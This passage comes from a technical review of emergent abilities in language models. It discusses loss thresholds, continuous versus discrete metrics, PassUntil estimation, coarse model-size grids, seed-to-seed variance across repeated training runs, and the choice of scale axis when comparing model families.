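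Models with the same loss got roughly the same score regardless of their size. When the researchers plotted scores against training compute, the sizes fell on different curves for most tasks. This is good evidence for using loss as the scale axis, at least within one model family. The long-trained 1.5-billion-parameter model scored above chance on the four hard benchmarks, while 6-billion-parameter models trained on 250 billion tokens or fewer stayed near chance. A definition based on size does not describe this result well, because the smaller model did better.

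Du and colleagues suggest that those four tasks show a threshold because they are harder than the other eight. RACE, one of the eight, also consists of multiple-choice exam questions, but the answers are in a passage included in the prompt. The explanation is plausible, though the paper has no measure of difficulty apart from the scores. Du and colleagues also found a threshold on three BIG-bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. They could not check the threshold in other model families, because the largest Pythia model still scored no better than guessing on MMLU and GSM8K, and Meta had not published LLaMA's scores from intermediate points in training.

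### The check with continuous metrics

To answer the objection about metrics, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with the probability of the correct option and with the Brier score. The probability stayed flat until the same threshold and then rose. The Brier score was already improving before the threshold, which looks like the gradual progress that Schaeffer and colleagues would predict.

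But on a four-option test, a model can improve its Brier score a lot without learning anything about the questions. If it always puts all its probability on option A, its average score is 1.5. If it instead gives every option 25%, its score falls to 0.75. Only scores below 0.75 are therefore evidence of ability, and the models reached such scores only after crossing the threshold.

They apply the same reasoning to the LaMDA tasks on which Schaeffer and colleagues had made jumps disappear. Their argument depends on a guess that the published Brier scores are averages over the options. If so, the chance score would be between 0.16 and 0.25 depending on the task, and only the largest LaMDA model does better. The smooth curves would then show small models becoming less overconfident, with the ability still absent in all but the largest model.

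### Whether equal loss means equal ability

The strongest support since then is a 2025 result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, described in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026). They found that models with equal loss have equal capabilities, even across different architectures and tokenizers, as long as the pretraining data is the same.

Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, found a similar pattern in a toy task. They trained small transformers of four sizes on interleaved number sequences, each with its own hidden rule and label, and tested whether a model could resume a sequence when its label reappeared. Larger models learned this from fewer examples, but all four sizes learned it at about the same loss, a squared error of 0.065. In another setting, the smallest model learned it at a loss about 0.02 higher than the rest. Continuing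 a sequence after seeing its first resumed value was a separate ability, with a threshold a little above 0.1. So different abilities probably don't share one threshold in general, even though four benchmarks shared a threshold of 2.2.

Changing the data can break the link between loss and ability. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, took Llama 2 models, which Meta had trained mostly on English, and trained them further on another language. One version of each model saw only the new language, and the other saw 20% English as well. They measured perplexity, which falls as loss falls, on text in the new language, and accuracy on multiple-choice tests in that language:

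| Model and new language | Perplexity with English | Accuracy with English | Perplexity without | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, Basque | 3.35 | 34.1% | 3.58 | 28.9% |
| 13 billion, Basque | 2.82 | 42.5% | 2.79 | 35.2% |
| 7 billion, Indonesian | 3.25 | 30.8% | 3.05 | 26.9% |

In the second and third rows, the model with the lower perplexity has the lower accuracy, so a difference in loss can't explain why the better model did better. It could explain the first row, where the better model also has the lower perplexity. During training, the smaller Basque model with English gained 8 points between steps 2,000 and 4,000, while the accuracy of the one without English never rose sharply.

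Elhady and colleagues trace the difference to the first few training steps. On a test of short number and letter puzzles, the model trained without English almost completely lost its ability to infer a task from solved examples, and recovered only part of that ability. Including English in just the first 10% of training prevented the damage to Basque scores.

This means that the threshold "below a loss of 2.2" describes only one family of models. It doesn't contradict the original experiments, which kept the training text fixed. Du and colleagues say that losses from different corpora and tokenizers aren't directly comparable, and the choice of validation text can change which of two models has the lower loss.

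Berti and colleagues object that the link between loss and ability is only a correlation, and suspect that the two have a common cause. They also cite Gu and colleagues (2025), who mixed synthetic biographies into a large body of web text. Below a critical share of biographies, the models memorised almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Gu and colleagues' explanation is that a model with limited capacity uses it for whatever reduces the loss most. If so, an ability's threshold depends on what else is in the training text. Even with identical data, a single threshold may be only approximate, since *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* reports that Pythia models of the same size gained an ability at different training steps, or never, depending on the random seed.

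### The threshold still needs a cutoff

Even with loss on the horizontal axis, a definition still needs a cutoff for when an ability counts as present. Suppose accuracy on a four-option test is 25% plus 4 percentage points for every 0.1 by which the loss is below 2.2. The ability then appears at a loss of 2.175 if the cutoff is 1 point above guessing, and at 2.0 if the cutoff is 8 points above. In the earlier example of a minimum model size, those losses correspond to 1.2 billion and 5.5 billion parameters.

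The curve in the example bends at 2.2 and then rises steadily without a jump, which is close to how Du and colleagues describe their results. Their formula allows a discontinuity at η but doesn't require one.

Guessing scores almost zero on GSM8K, but a cutoff just above zero could still miss early improvement. Even with the test's 1,319 questions, successive models could all score zero while their true success rate is around 0.05% and already rising.

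### Sampling until the model succeeds

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, measure low success rates with a method called PassUntil. It samples answers to the same question, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, until r of them are correct. If this takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. For example, if r is 2 and the second correct answer comes on attempt 4,000, the estimate is 0.05%, a rate at which a single attempt would almost certainly score zero.

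They set r to 1 or 2 and average the estimates over all the questions. On most tasks they stop after 100,000 attempts, which limits the resolution to about one success in 100,000 per question, although the paper's title calls it "infinite". Easy questions need very few attempts, which is an advantage over using a fixed number for every question.

They prove that r/K is the maximum likelihood estimate, the rate under which the observed result is most probable, but they don't discuss that it is too high on average because of lucky early successes. With a true rate of 0.1%, the average estimate is about 0.69% if r is 1 and 0.2% if r is 2. For r of 2 or more, (r − 1)/(K − 1) would remove this bias.

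### Accelerated emergence

With success rates for small models in hand, Hu and colleagues could ask what shape the curve should have if nothing unusual happens. They start, as Schaeffer and colleagues did, from a loss on each answer token that follows a power law. They assume that a good enough model could get every token right and that all the tokens improve at the same rate α. The probability P of a correct answer is then

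P(N) = exp(−c × N^(−α))

Taking the logarithm and changing the sign gives −ln P = c × N^(−α). A second logarithm gives

F(N) = ln(−ln P) = ln c − α × ln N

This is a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of model size. Their Definition 1 classifies tasks by how F departs from that line. F falls as the model improves, so a convex curve means progress is slowing down relative to the power law, and a concave curve, which they call "accelerated emergence", means it is speeding up.

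The three cases are easiest to tell apart from −ln P. In this invented example, each of four models is ten times as large as the one before:

| Category | −ln P | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling-law growth (straight line) | 8, 4, 2, 1 | 0.03%, 1.8%, 14%, 37% |
| Sub-scaling growth (convex) | 8, 3, 1.5, 1 | 0.03%, 5.0%, 22%, 37% |
| Accelerated emergence (concave) | 8, 6, 3, 1 | 0.03%, 0.25%, 5.0%, 37% |

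In the first row, −ln P halves every time. In the last row it falls by a quarter, then by half, then by two thirds.

Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters. Three tasks followed the straight line closely: the programming problems of HumanEval, questions about dates, and Emoji Movie, a BIG-bench task in which the model names a film from a row of emojis. Emoji Movie is therefore not emergent by this definition, although researchers often cite it as an example of an emergent ability.

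They then tried eight BIG-bench tasks with deliberately unnatural patterns. In one, called Dates, the model sees four examples of dates like 2015-10-22 rewritten as !10!22!2015! and has to rewrite another date the same way. Five of the eight tasks gave concave curves. The main text attributes the other three results to missing estimates for the smallest models, which never succeeded in 100,000 attempts. However, the appendix says performance on one of these three, a two-digit arithmetic task, got worse with scale. The curve shapes are at most suggestive, because each task had only 20 questions and each series had only seven model sizes.

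### The explanations they tested

A popular explanation for emergence is that a task has several steps and the model has to get all of them right. Hu and colleagues prove that if each step follows the power law, this gives a convex curve, which is the wrong shape for emergence, unless all the steps improve at the same rate. The value of −ln P for the task is the sum of the values for the steps. Suppose that with each tenfold increase in size, one step goes from 10 to 1 to 0.1 and another from 2 to 1 to 0.5. The totals are 12, 2 and 0.6, so the total first falls to a sixth of its previous value and then only to about a third. Improvement slows because the first step's value shrinks quickly, leaving the slower step to make up most of the total.

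Their alternative is that the model contains several circuits, parts of the network that can each solve the task, and succeeds if the best one does. Suppose one circuit's −ln P goes from 6 to 5 to 4.2 and another's from 60 to 6 to 0.6. The best circuit's values are then 6, 5 and 0.6, which form a concave curve because the second circuit overtakes the first at the third value.

A formula based on two circuits fitted the five tasks better than a straight line did. This is weak evidence, because the formula has four adjustable parameters where the line has two, and there were at most seven points to fit. Nobody looked for the circuits inside the models, and the paper calls its validation "superficial".

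### Dependence on the baseline law

The classification depends on the assumption that ordinary growth is a straight line. Lucky guesses alone can bend the line, because guessing acts like a second circuit that never improves. If a guesser succeeds 1% of the time, the values of −ln P in the first row of the table change from 8, 4, 2 and 1 to about 4.6, 3.6, 1.9 and 1.0. The curve becomes concave, so the task would count as accelerated emergence even though the underlying ability still follows the power law.

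To avoid problems with guessing, Hu and colleagues removed nine Emoji Movie questions whose answers were common words and restricted PassUntil to tasks on which guessing scores zero. This restriction excludes MMLU and C-Eval, two of the four benchmarks with a loss threshold. Subtracting the chance level before taking the logarithm would not work for models that score at or below chance, because the logarithm would be undefined.

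A ceiling has the opposite effect. If some questions are unsolvable, −ln P can't fall to zero, and an otherwise straight line becomes convex.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) ran the best test of the baseline on ordinary benchmarks in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They trained models of up to 17 billion parameters at Apple and found that −ln(accuracy), with accuracy corrected for chance on multiple-choice tests, followed a power law in training compute on twelve benchmarks. Because they kept the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed, compute grew with the square of model size, so −ln(accuracy) also followed a power law in model size. Predictions for runs with up to 6.7 times the compute were off by 2.0 percentage points on average, slightly less than the 2.5 points for a power law with a break in it.

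This supports the baseline, but not in the range where accelerated emergence would start. For these predictions, Krajewski and colleagues fitted only runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy.

Researchers also disagree about what the baseline means. Hu and colleagues regard it as ordinary growth. *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (2025) derives the same formula for the probability that each correct token is among a model's top few choices, but presents the resulting S-shaped curve as an explanation of emergence.

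### Where the two definitions disagree

The definitions agree on GPT-3's three-digit addition, assuming that loss fell with model size as usual. Only the large models scored much above zero, and the exponent calculated earlier steepened from about −0.08 to −0.94, which makes F concave. Guessing doesn't explain the steepening, because subtracting a chance level of 0.1% changes the first exponent only to about −0.11.

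The two definitions give different results for the simplest curve that fits the loss formula. Suppose a score is exactly zero up to some model size and then gains 5 points with each doubling: 5%, 10%, 15%, 20%. This is clearly emergence by Du and colleagues' definition. But −ln P is 3.0, 2.3, 1.9 and 1.6, so it falls by 23%, then 18%, then 15%. Because these percentage falls get smaller, the curve is sub-scaling growth by Definition 1, the opposite of accelerated emergence. Any score that rises from zero in a straight line against the logarithm of model size has a convex F until it reaches about 37%.

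F can also be concave when even the smallest model does the task reasonably well. For example, four models that score 37%, 41%, 55% and 82% at equal steps in log size would give a concave F. The Dates task is a milder, real example, because its success rates rose smoothly from the smallest model onwards and still counted as accelerated.

GSM8K is the best case from published benchmarks. Du and colleagues call it emergent, with a training-loss threshold of 2.2. In Krajewski and colleagues' models, it followed the straight line, though with the largest error of the twelve benchmarks, 5.6 points. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, sampled many answers from Pythia checkpoints spanning about five orders of magnitude in compute. For a single attempt per problem, their best fit was a power law plus a constant of about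 2, which makes the curve convex.

Neither study found acceleration on GSM8K, so performance on it would not count as accelerated emergence under Definition 1. The Pythia result also depends on how finely performance is measured. Du and colleagues report that the largest Pythia model scores no better than chance on GSM8K, while repeated sampling gave success rates high enough to fit a curve.

The convex fit shouldn't be taken too literally. A constant of 2 would cap the success rate at e^−2, or about 14%, regardless of training compute, but later models from other families have scored above 90%. The formula that Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues used can't produce a concave curve, so it could not have detected acceleration. When they replaced compute with separate terms for parameters and tokens, the constant rose to 3.87, which would lower the cap to about 2%. Whether a curve counts as accelerated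 can therefore depend on the formula fitted to it as well as on the model's scores.

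## Whether the jump survives more model sizes and repeated training runs

The definitions so far give different ways to interpret a scaling curve, but they take the curve itself as given. Each point on a published curve is usually one model from one training run, and most model families have only a few models. A jump between two points could therefore be a gradual rise across intermediate sizes that nobody tested, or the result of an unlucky run at the smaller size and a lucky one at the larger size.

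### Gaps between model sizes

Wei and colleagues list the size and training compute of every model in the six families they discuss. The last two columns show how many times larger the biggest model is than the next one down:

| Family | Number of sizes | Gap in parameters | Gap in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 13 | 2 times | 5 times |
| GPT-3 | 8 | 13 times | 14 times |
| Gopher | 4 | 39 times | 43 times |
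| Chinchilla | 4 | 10 times | 66 times |
| Anthropic | 4 | 4 times | 4 times |
| PaLM | 3 | 9 times | 9 times |

These gaps between model sizes matter for Wei's list of 137 abilities. Of the 92 benchmark entries that first appear in a family's largest model, 84 come from GPT-3, Chinchilla or PaLM, where nobody tested a model between the largest and one about a tenth of its size.

Smooth improvement can look like a jump when there is such a gap between model sizes. Suppose a model family has the same four sizes as Chinchilla, and its ratio of right to wrong answers is proportional to the square of the number of parameters, reaching 1 at 22 billion. The four models would score 0.04%, 0.4%, 9% and 91%, which looks like a jump. By the same formula, models with 14, 28 and 56 billion parameters would score 29%, 62% and 87%.

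Schaeffer and colleagues list testing too few large models as one of three causes of apparent jumps, along with the choice of metric and short tests. The artificial jump they created with handwritten digits was stronger when they used few network sizes. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) raises the same problem about PaLM, whose performance between its three sizes is unknown.

One version of this objection is that a model with 1,000,000 parameters surely can't be guessing if one with 1,000,001 gets 90% right. Wei replies that this is reasonable in theory, but that developers don't train models so close in size. Even if they did, the score would still be flat up to some size, and nobody could extrapolate the rise from the flat part.

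In this reply, Wei gives up the claim of discontinuity and defends those of presence and unpredictability, which seems the right choice. Wei also says that some behaviour is unpredictable even from models with half the compute. GPT-3's results on three-digit addition give this some support, because the score rose from 0.9% to 8.4% between one model and another with 1.9 times the compute. But the much bigger rise, to 80%, came with a 14-fold increase in compute.

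Pooling models from many families can fill the gaps. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* does this with 77 models and four BIG-bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Performance on all four followed smooth S-shaped curves.

This is good evidence that the original curves had too few points to show the shape of the rise. It is weaker evidence about any one model family, because the horizontal axis shows general capability calculated from other benchmarks. The researchers also chose to fit an S-shaped curve, so the models with mid-range scores are better evidence of a gradual rise than the fitted curve is.

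### One run at each size

Extra model sizes don't remove the effect of luck. Suppose a training run either learns a task completely or doesn't learn it at all, and the chance of success at five increasing sizes is 5%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 95%. A developer trains one model of each size. The results form a single clean step if every model below some size fails and every model above it succeeds:

| Position of the step | Calculation | Probability |
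|---|---|---|
| Between the 1st and 2nd sizes | 0.95 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.95 | 7.2% |
| Between the 2nd and 3rd | 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.95 | 28.9% |
| Between the 3rd and 4th | 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.95 | 28.9% |
| Between the 4th and 5th | 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.95 | 7.2% |

So the developer sees a clean step about 72% of the time, although the chance of success never rises by more than 30 percentage points from one size to the next. In another 27% of cases the results go up and down, and in the remaining 1% all five models succeed or all five fail.

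The model size at which the step appears is mostly luck. If two developers both get a clean step, they get it at the same size only 34% of the time. Luck might explain why GPT-3's score on the BIG-bench arithmetic test jumps at 13 billion parameters and LaMDA's at 68 billion, but differences in training data could also explain it. Without repeated runs, nobody can tell how much of the difference is luck.

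Averaging over many runs would recover the gentle rise from 5% to 95%, but reporting the most common result (the mode) would show a switch from failure to success around the middle size. The breakthroughness score also depends on whether runs are averaged. It's 3.8 for the average curve, close to the 4 that equal steps would get, but a clean step from a single run makes the formula divide by zero.

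### Hundreds of runs at each size

Zhao and colleagues tested this idea on transformers small enough to train hundreds of times. In the addition task, a model learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. It wrote each sum backwards, with hints in the text to help it line up the digits. In the counting task, a model learned to count from one number to another in sequences of up to 30 and then had to write sequences of 60.

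The researchers trained models of each size with 200 random seeds for addition and 250 for counting. They varied the size by adding either layers or attention heads, the parts of a layer that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on.

Connecting the runs that share a seed number gives one scaling curve per seed. On counting, seed 93 had the highest breakthroughness and seed 205 the highest linearity. Performance jumps on the first curve and climbs steadily on the second, even though the data and training settings were the same. These are the extremes among 250 curves, so they show that both shapes can occur, but not how often. The number 93 has no special significance, because the same seed gives unrelated starting values to models of different sizes. Each curve is therefore a series of separate draws, as in the five-size example.

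At many model sizes, the runs formed two clusters, one that failed on the longer inputs and one that did well. A curve jumps when one model falls in the low cluster and the next larger model falls in the high one.

In this experiment too, the most common addition accuracy across runs rose sharply at a certain size, while the mean rose more evenly. Zhao and colleagues separated the share of successful runs, meaning those that scored above 20%, from the average score of those runs. For example, if 40% of runs succeed with an average of 50%, and the rest score zero, the overall mean is 20%. The mean could then rise to 32% either because 64% of runs succeed or because the successful runs average 80%. Both the share and the average rose gradually in the experiment, except between two and three layers.

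Both tasks require a model to handle longer inputs than it saw in training. Repeated runs often differ a lot on tests of this kind, even when they perform almost identically on familiar inputs. The results therefore show that luck can produce these curves, but other abilities may depend less on luck.

### Whether the metric creates the clusters

Exact match magnifies small differences in accuracy per digit, so it alone could split the runs into clusters. Zhao and colleagues therefore also used a continuous measure of error. For each answer, they took the loss on the token the model predicted worst, and averaged these losses over the test.

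An ordinary average over tokens would have hidden the failures. If a model gives the right token a probability of 99% at 39 positions and 1% at one other, its average loss is low, at 0.12, but its worst loss is 4.6.

When error was measured on the worst token, the addition runs still formed two clusters. On counting, the failed runs were more spread out and formed a wide bump. One wrong digit makes a sum wrong, so the worst token is a reasonable thing to measure, though it may be harsh. The error also has no cutoff that could create a jump. This counts against the view that continuous metrics always turn apparent emergence into smooth improvement.

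### A threshold that single runs usually miss

One change in these experiments was abrupt even with all the runs included. The smallest addition models never managed the longer sums, but once models had three layers or two heads, some runs did very well. There was no intermediate size at which the best runs were mediocre. Zhao and colleagues call this threshold the minimum capacity for the task. On counting, one-layer models failed however wide they were, despite near-perfect accuracy on the lengths they had trained on.

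The smallest model size capable of the ability was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so a developer with one run per size would probably overestimate the threshold. If 5% of runs succeed at some size, there is about a 60% chance that ten runs would all fail. It would take 59 runs to have a 95% chance of at least one success.

Even 200 failures can't prove that success is impossible, since a true success rate of 1.5% would produce them about 5% of the time. Layers and heads also come in whole numbers, so nobody can check what happens between two layers and three. (The paper's appendix lists two-layer addition models among those with the clearest clusters, which is hard to reconcile with a minimum of three layers.)

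### Partly reset language models

Training a large language model from scratch 80 times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues reset part of existing models. They took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and replaced the final attention layer and the output layer with random values, using 80 different seeds. They then continued training all the parameters on a mixture of news text and MMLU practice questions.

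| Model | Share of MMLU questions in the mixture | Accuracy of the 80 runs on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 5% | Most near 0% |
| 0.5 billion | 10% | One cluster near 0%, another at 25% or more |
| 0.5 billion | Over 20% | All around 25% or higher |
| 1.5 billion | 10% | All around 25% or higher |

The two clusters in the second row also appeared in the loss on the correct answers, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single cluster. The general training loss formed only one cluster, so the split doesn't seem to come from some runs training badly.

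However, 25% is only chance level. Runs near 0% had failed to produce an answer in the required format, and many of those near 25% had learned little more than to name an option. Ordinary multiple-choice grading compares only the four options, so it would give both kinds of run about 25%. Measuring the loss on the correct letter doesn't solve this, because that loss also falls when a model learns to name an option. The experiment is therefore better evidence of randomness in learning the answer format than in learning the knowledge that MMLU tests.

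The larger model also went through its training data five times and the smaller one only twice, so size may not be the only reason the larger model was more reliable. Every run kept the lower layers of the same pretrained model, so the 80 runs can't show how much full training runs would vary. Full runs might vary more, since they would share no pretrained layers, or less, since ordinary pretraining is much longer than this attempt to repair a damaged model.

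### Learning one of two grammar rules

Zhao and colleagues trained models from scratch on a grammar task, with 80 seeds per setting. The models turned statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" The training examples fitted both a rule that moves the first auxiliary verb and a rule that moves the main one. Only the second rule is right for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". The test used sentences of this kind, so a model that always moves the first auxiliary scores 0% and one that always moves the main auxiliary scores 100%.

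Three-layer models clustered around 70%. With six layers, most runs reached 100%, but some scored 0%. The larger models applied a rule more consistently, but which rule depended on the seed. A developer who trained only one six-layer model and saw it score 0% might conclude that the extra layers had destroyed the ability, although most other runs would have led to the opposite conclusion.

Averaging over runs doesn't always give a smooth curve. The researchers kept the model the same and added sentences that favour the right rule. Mean accuracy jumped from near 0% to about 80% once these made up 10% of the sentences they varied, though individual runs at that point were still split between the two rules.

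### Ten runs of each Pythia model

The best evidence from ordinary pretraining comes from the Pythia family. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) added nine training runs to the existing one at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. They varied both the initial parameters and the order of the data, and saved 154 checkpoints from every run.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* uses these runs to find when each model learns a task. In the main example, the model sees a string of digits, then the same string without its last digit, and has to supply the missing digit. At the smaller sizes, only some runs learned this. At 160 and 410 million parameters, all ten runs learned it, but at different times. Larger models learned it earlier on average.

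Ten successes out of ten are still compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%. The criterion is also narrow, because it tests each run on a single prompt. In a later check with several copying prompts, the researchers included only runs that solved all of them, and they list only seven of the ten 410-million-parameter runs.

Within a single run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. This metric is continuous, so a cutoff in the scoring can't explain the rise. But the checkpoints in this part of training are 1,000 steps, or about 2 billion tokens, apart. "Abrupt" here means within about 0.7% of the training run, and the probability could have risen smoothly over that interval.

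The jump also came at different times for different prompts on the same task, which is one reason the researchers used a single prompt. A benchmark average could therefore rise gradually during training even if the model suddenly learned to answer each question.

### What changed inside the models

To find out what caused the jumps, the researchers compared the checkpoint just before each jump with the one just after. They ran the earlier checkpoint on the prompt, but replaced one attention head's pattern (the weights it gives to earlier tokens) with the one from the later checkpoint. After doing this for every head, they picked the 16 with the largest effect on the probability of the correct token and replaced their patterns together.

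This recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints, so the earlier model already had most of what it needed except the ability to attend to the right tokens. In the copying task, one important head learned to attend to the previous token and another to the token to copy from. The researchers chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt, which somewhat inflates the result, but it is still much better evidence of a real internal change than the shape of a curve.

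The researchers explain the advantage of larger models by proposing that each head learns separately, so having more heads improves the odds that one learns a useful pattern. Suppose each head has a 5% chance of learning it. The chance that at least one does is then 34% with 8 heads, 56% with 16, 81% with 32 and 96% with 64. Every run either has the pattern or lacks it, but the share of runs that have it rises smoothly. This is a simplification, since copying needs at least two heads to learn different patterns. The researchers also leave open whether their results apply to models above 1 billion parameters or to more complex abilities.

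### Why benchmark averages vary so little

Repeated runs mostly get similar benchmark scores, even if abilities depend this much on luck. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their initial parameters. The standard deviation between runs was 0.1 percentage points on HellaSwag, a common-sense test on which the models averaged 70.1%. It was 0.5 points on GSM8K, where the average was 4.1%, and 1.8 points on the programming test HumanEval, where the average was 11.9%.

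This is the best reason to doubt that seeds matter much for large models. But scores on MMLU, the test with the clearest jump in this study, had not begun to rise in these runs. The ten models averaged 25.9% after 210 billion tokens. When Madaan and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model for longer, its score jumped at about 800 billion tokens, under both accuracy and a continuous metric. They repeated only the shorter runs, so we can't tell from their results whether the jump would come at the same point in training with another seed.

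The ten models did know some of the material. They scored 37.5% on MMLU when they chose between the texts of the answers instead of the letters A to D. This suggests that the later jump came partly from learning the format, as in the Qwen experiment.

Van der Wal and colleagues likewise found that the Pythia runs had consistent average accuracy. They identified only two outliers among the 50, both 410-million-parameter runs with sudden spikes in training loss. However, they counted a run as an outlier if it was more than two standard deviations from the mean for its size, and this rule would miss an even split. If five runs scored 0% and five scored 100%, each would be only about one standard deviation from the mean.

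Individual answers varied more between runs than the averages did. On two science tests, agreement between runs ended up about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Differences like these can cancel out in an average. If a benchmark tested 1,000 separate abilities, and each run had a 50% chance of learning each one, total scores would have a standard deviation of only 1.6 percentage points.

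Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found a similar pattern in next-token probabilities. They compared five Pythia runs at each size. The runs became more alike while they were learning word frequencies, then moved apart between about steps 256 and 2,000 as they began to use context. After that, runs of the larger models slowly became more alike again, but runs of the smallest models ended about as different from one another as they began. On rare tokens, the runs finished further apart than they started.

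The models became less alike even though loss fell throughout, so they were all getting better at prediction. The large differences on rare tokens fit the earlier point that a task may contribute only a tiny share of the average loss.

### Each definition with repeated runs

Wei and colleagues' definition treats an ability as either present or absent at a given model size, but repeated training runs at the same size can give different results, so presence becomes a probability. In the five-size example, the ability is present at the first size if one success in many runs is enough, at the third if half the runs must succeed, and at the fifth if 90% must. If every run must succeed, it isn't present at any of the five. Anyone claiming that an ability is present should therefore report the number of runs and the share that succeeded. Ten runs are enough to distinguish rare from near-certain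 success, but a measured rate of 50% would have a standard error of 16 percentage points.

Anyone who calls an improvement sharp has to specify whether they mean single runs or all runs of a given size, because every run can improve suddenly while the share of successful runs rises smoothly. A discontinuity in the average over runs would also be a different finding from a jump in one run, and a curve with one run per size can't show which of the two occurred.

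Even where the metric doesn't create the jump, the smooth change in the chance of success also gives some support to the sceptics in the argument about metrics, who think a gradual change can lie behind a sudden rise in published scores.

The definition based on pretraining loss would also need a probability if runs with the same loss can differ in ability. The threshold would then be the loss at which an ability becomes likely, with exceptions on either side. Whether an ability counts as accelerated emergence can depend on whether the researcher averages the runs first. In the five-size example, the average success rates give values of −ln P of 3.0, 1.6, 0.69, 0.22 and 0.05. If the sizes are evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis, this counts as accelerated emergence, because −ln P falls by a larger proportion at each step. A clean step from single runs can't be classified, because the logarithm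 of zero is undefined.

The surprise criterion changes most for a developer who can afford only one large run. At the middle size in the example, even a forecaster who knew the exact success rate would mispredict the outcome of that run half the time. The forecast should therefore be a probability, and one unexpected result would be only weak evidence against it.

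## Which measure of scale is used and whether model families can be compared

An ability is called emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so researchers have to choose how to measure a model's scale. They can rank models by parameter count, amount of training text or training compute, and these rankings often differ.

### The same results on different axes

Within a single early family, the choice usually mattered little. Most developers gave every model size about the same amount of text, so compute grew in proportion to parameters, and Wei and colleagues got similar curves with either on the axis. Between families, the order can change completely. These five models come from their appendix:

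| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B | 62 billion | 780 billion | 2.9 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1,340 billion | 5.6 × 10²³ |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 674 billion | 5.5 × 10²³ |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 325 billion | 5.5 × 10²³ |

The table lists the models from fewest parameters to most. Sorting them by training tokens instead gives GPT-3, Gopher, LaMDA, PaLM and Chinchilla, which moves Chinchilla from first to last.

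Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU and Gopher 60.0%. Gopher has four times as many parameters, but Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text, so the 7.6-point difference is a fall on a parameter axis and a rise on a token axis. The two models' training compute differs by only 3%, so on a compute axis the line between them is nearly vertical. Depending on the axis, the same two results could look like a decline with scale, gradual progress or a sudden jump.

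Equal compute doesn't guarantee equal ability. The 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 and the 29-billion-parameter LaMDA both took 2.3 × 10²² FLOPs to train. With that much compute, GPT-3's score on the BIG-bench arithmetic test had already jumped, while LaMDA's stayed near zero until 68 billion parameters. GPT-3 was trained on more than twice as much text, which might explain the difference, but the smaller GPT-3 models were trained on just as much and still scored near zero. The cause of LaMDA's jump is also unclear, because the 68-billion-parameter model was trained on 2.2 times as much text as the 29-billion one, which a plot against parameters doesn't show.

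(Anyone replotting these data should recalculate the compute. The appendix gives Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model a tenth of the FLOPs that its parameters and tokens imply, which would put it to the left of the 12-billion-parameter model.)

Mixture-of-experts models have more parameters per unit of training compute than ordinary models, because they divide many of their parameters into blocks called experts and use only a few blocks for each token. Suppose such a model has 400 billion parameters, uses 40 billion of them per token and trains on a trillion tokens. By the usual estimate, training takes 6 × 40 billion × 1 trillion, or 2.4 × 10²³ FLOPs. An ordinary 70-billion-parameter model would need 4.2 × 10²³ FLOPs for the same text. The mixture-of-experts model therefore has nearly six times as many parameters but uses a little over half the compute.

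*Small-Scale Experiments* compares six ways of counting a model's parameters, which differ partly in whether they include the embedding table, the part of a model that turns each token into a list of numbers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 768 numbers for each, the table has 38 million parameters. That is almost a third of a 125-million-parameter model, but a tiny share of the largest models. All six counts still gave reasonable scaling laws for loss.

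Wei and colleagues concede that no single measure captures every aspect of scale, and suggest treating emergence as a function of many correlated variables. This is sensible, but it leaves "larger" undefined when one model is ahead on some variables and behind on others. A cautious rule would call one model larger than another only if it has at least as many parameters and training tokens and at least as much training compute. Under this rule, only two of the ten possible pairs in the table can be ranked: Gopher is larger than GPT-3, and Chinchilla is larger than PaLM 62B.

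### Fourteen tasks on which the smaller model did better

Wei and colleagues' own paper contains the best-known counterexample to their definition, at least if the definition applies across model families. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, PaLM 62B performs better than chance, while LaMDA 137B and GPT-3 175B perform near chance. The tasks include spotting anachronisms, solving logic grid puzzles, naming a film from emojis and answering questions in Persian. PaLM 62B has about a third of GPT-3's parameters and slightly less training compute, and it has under half of LaMDA's parameters and about half its training compute.

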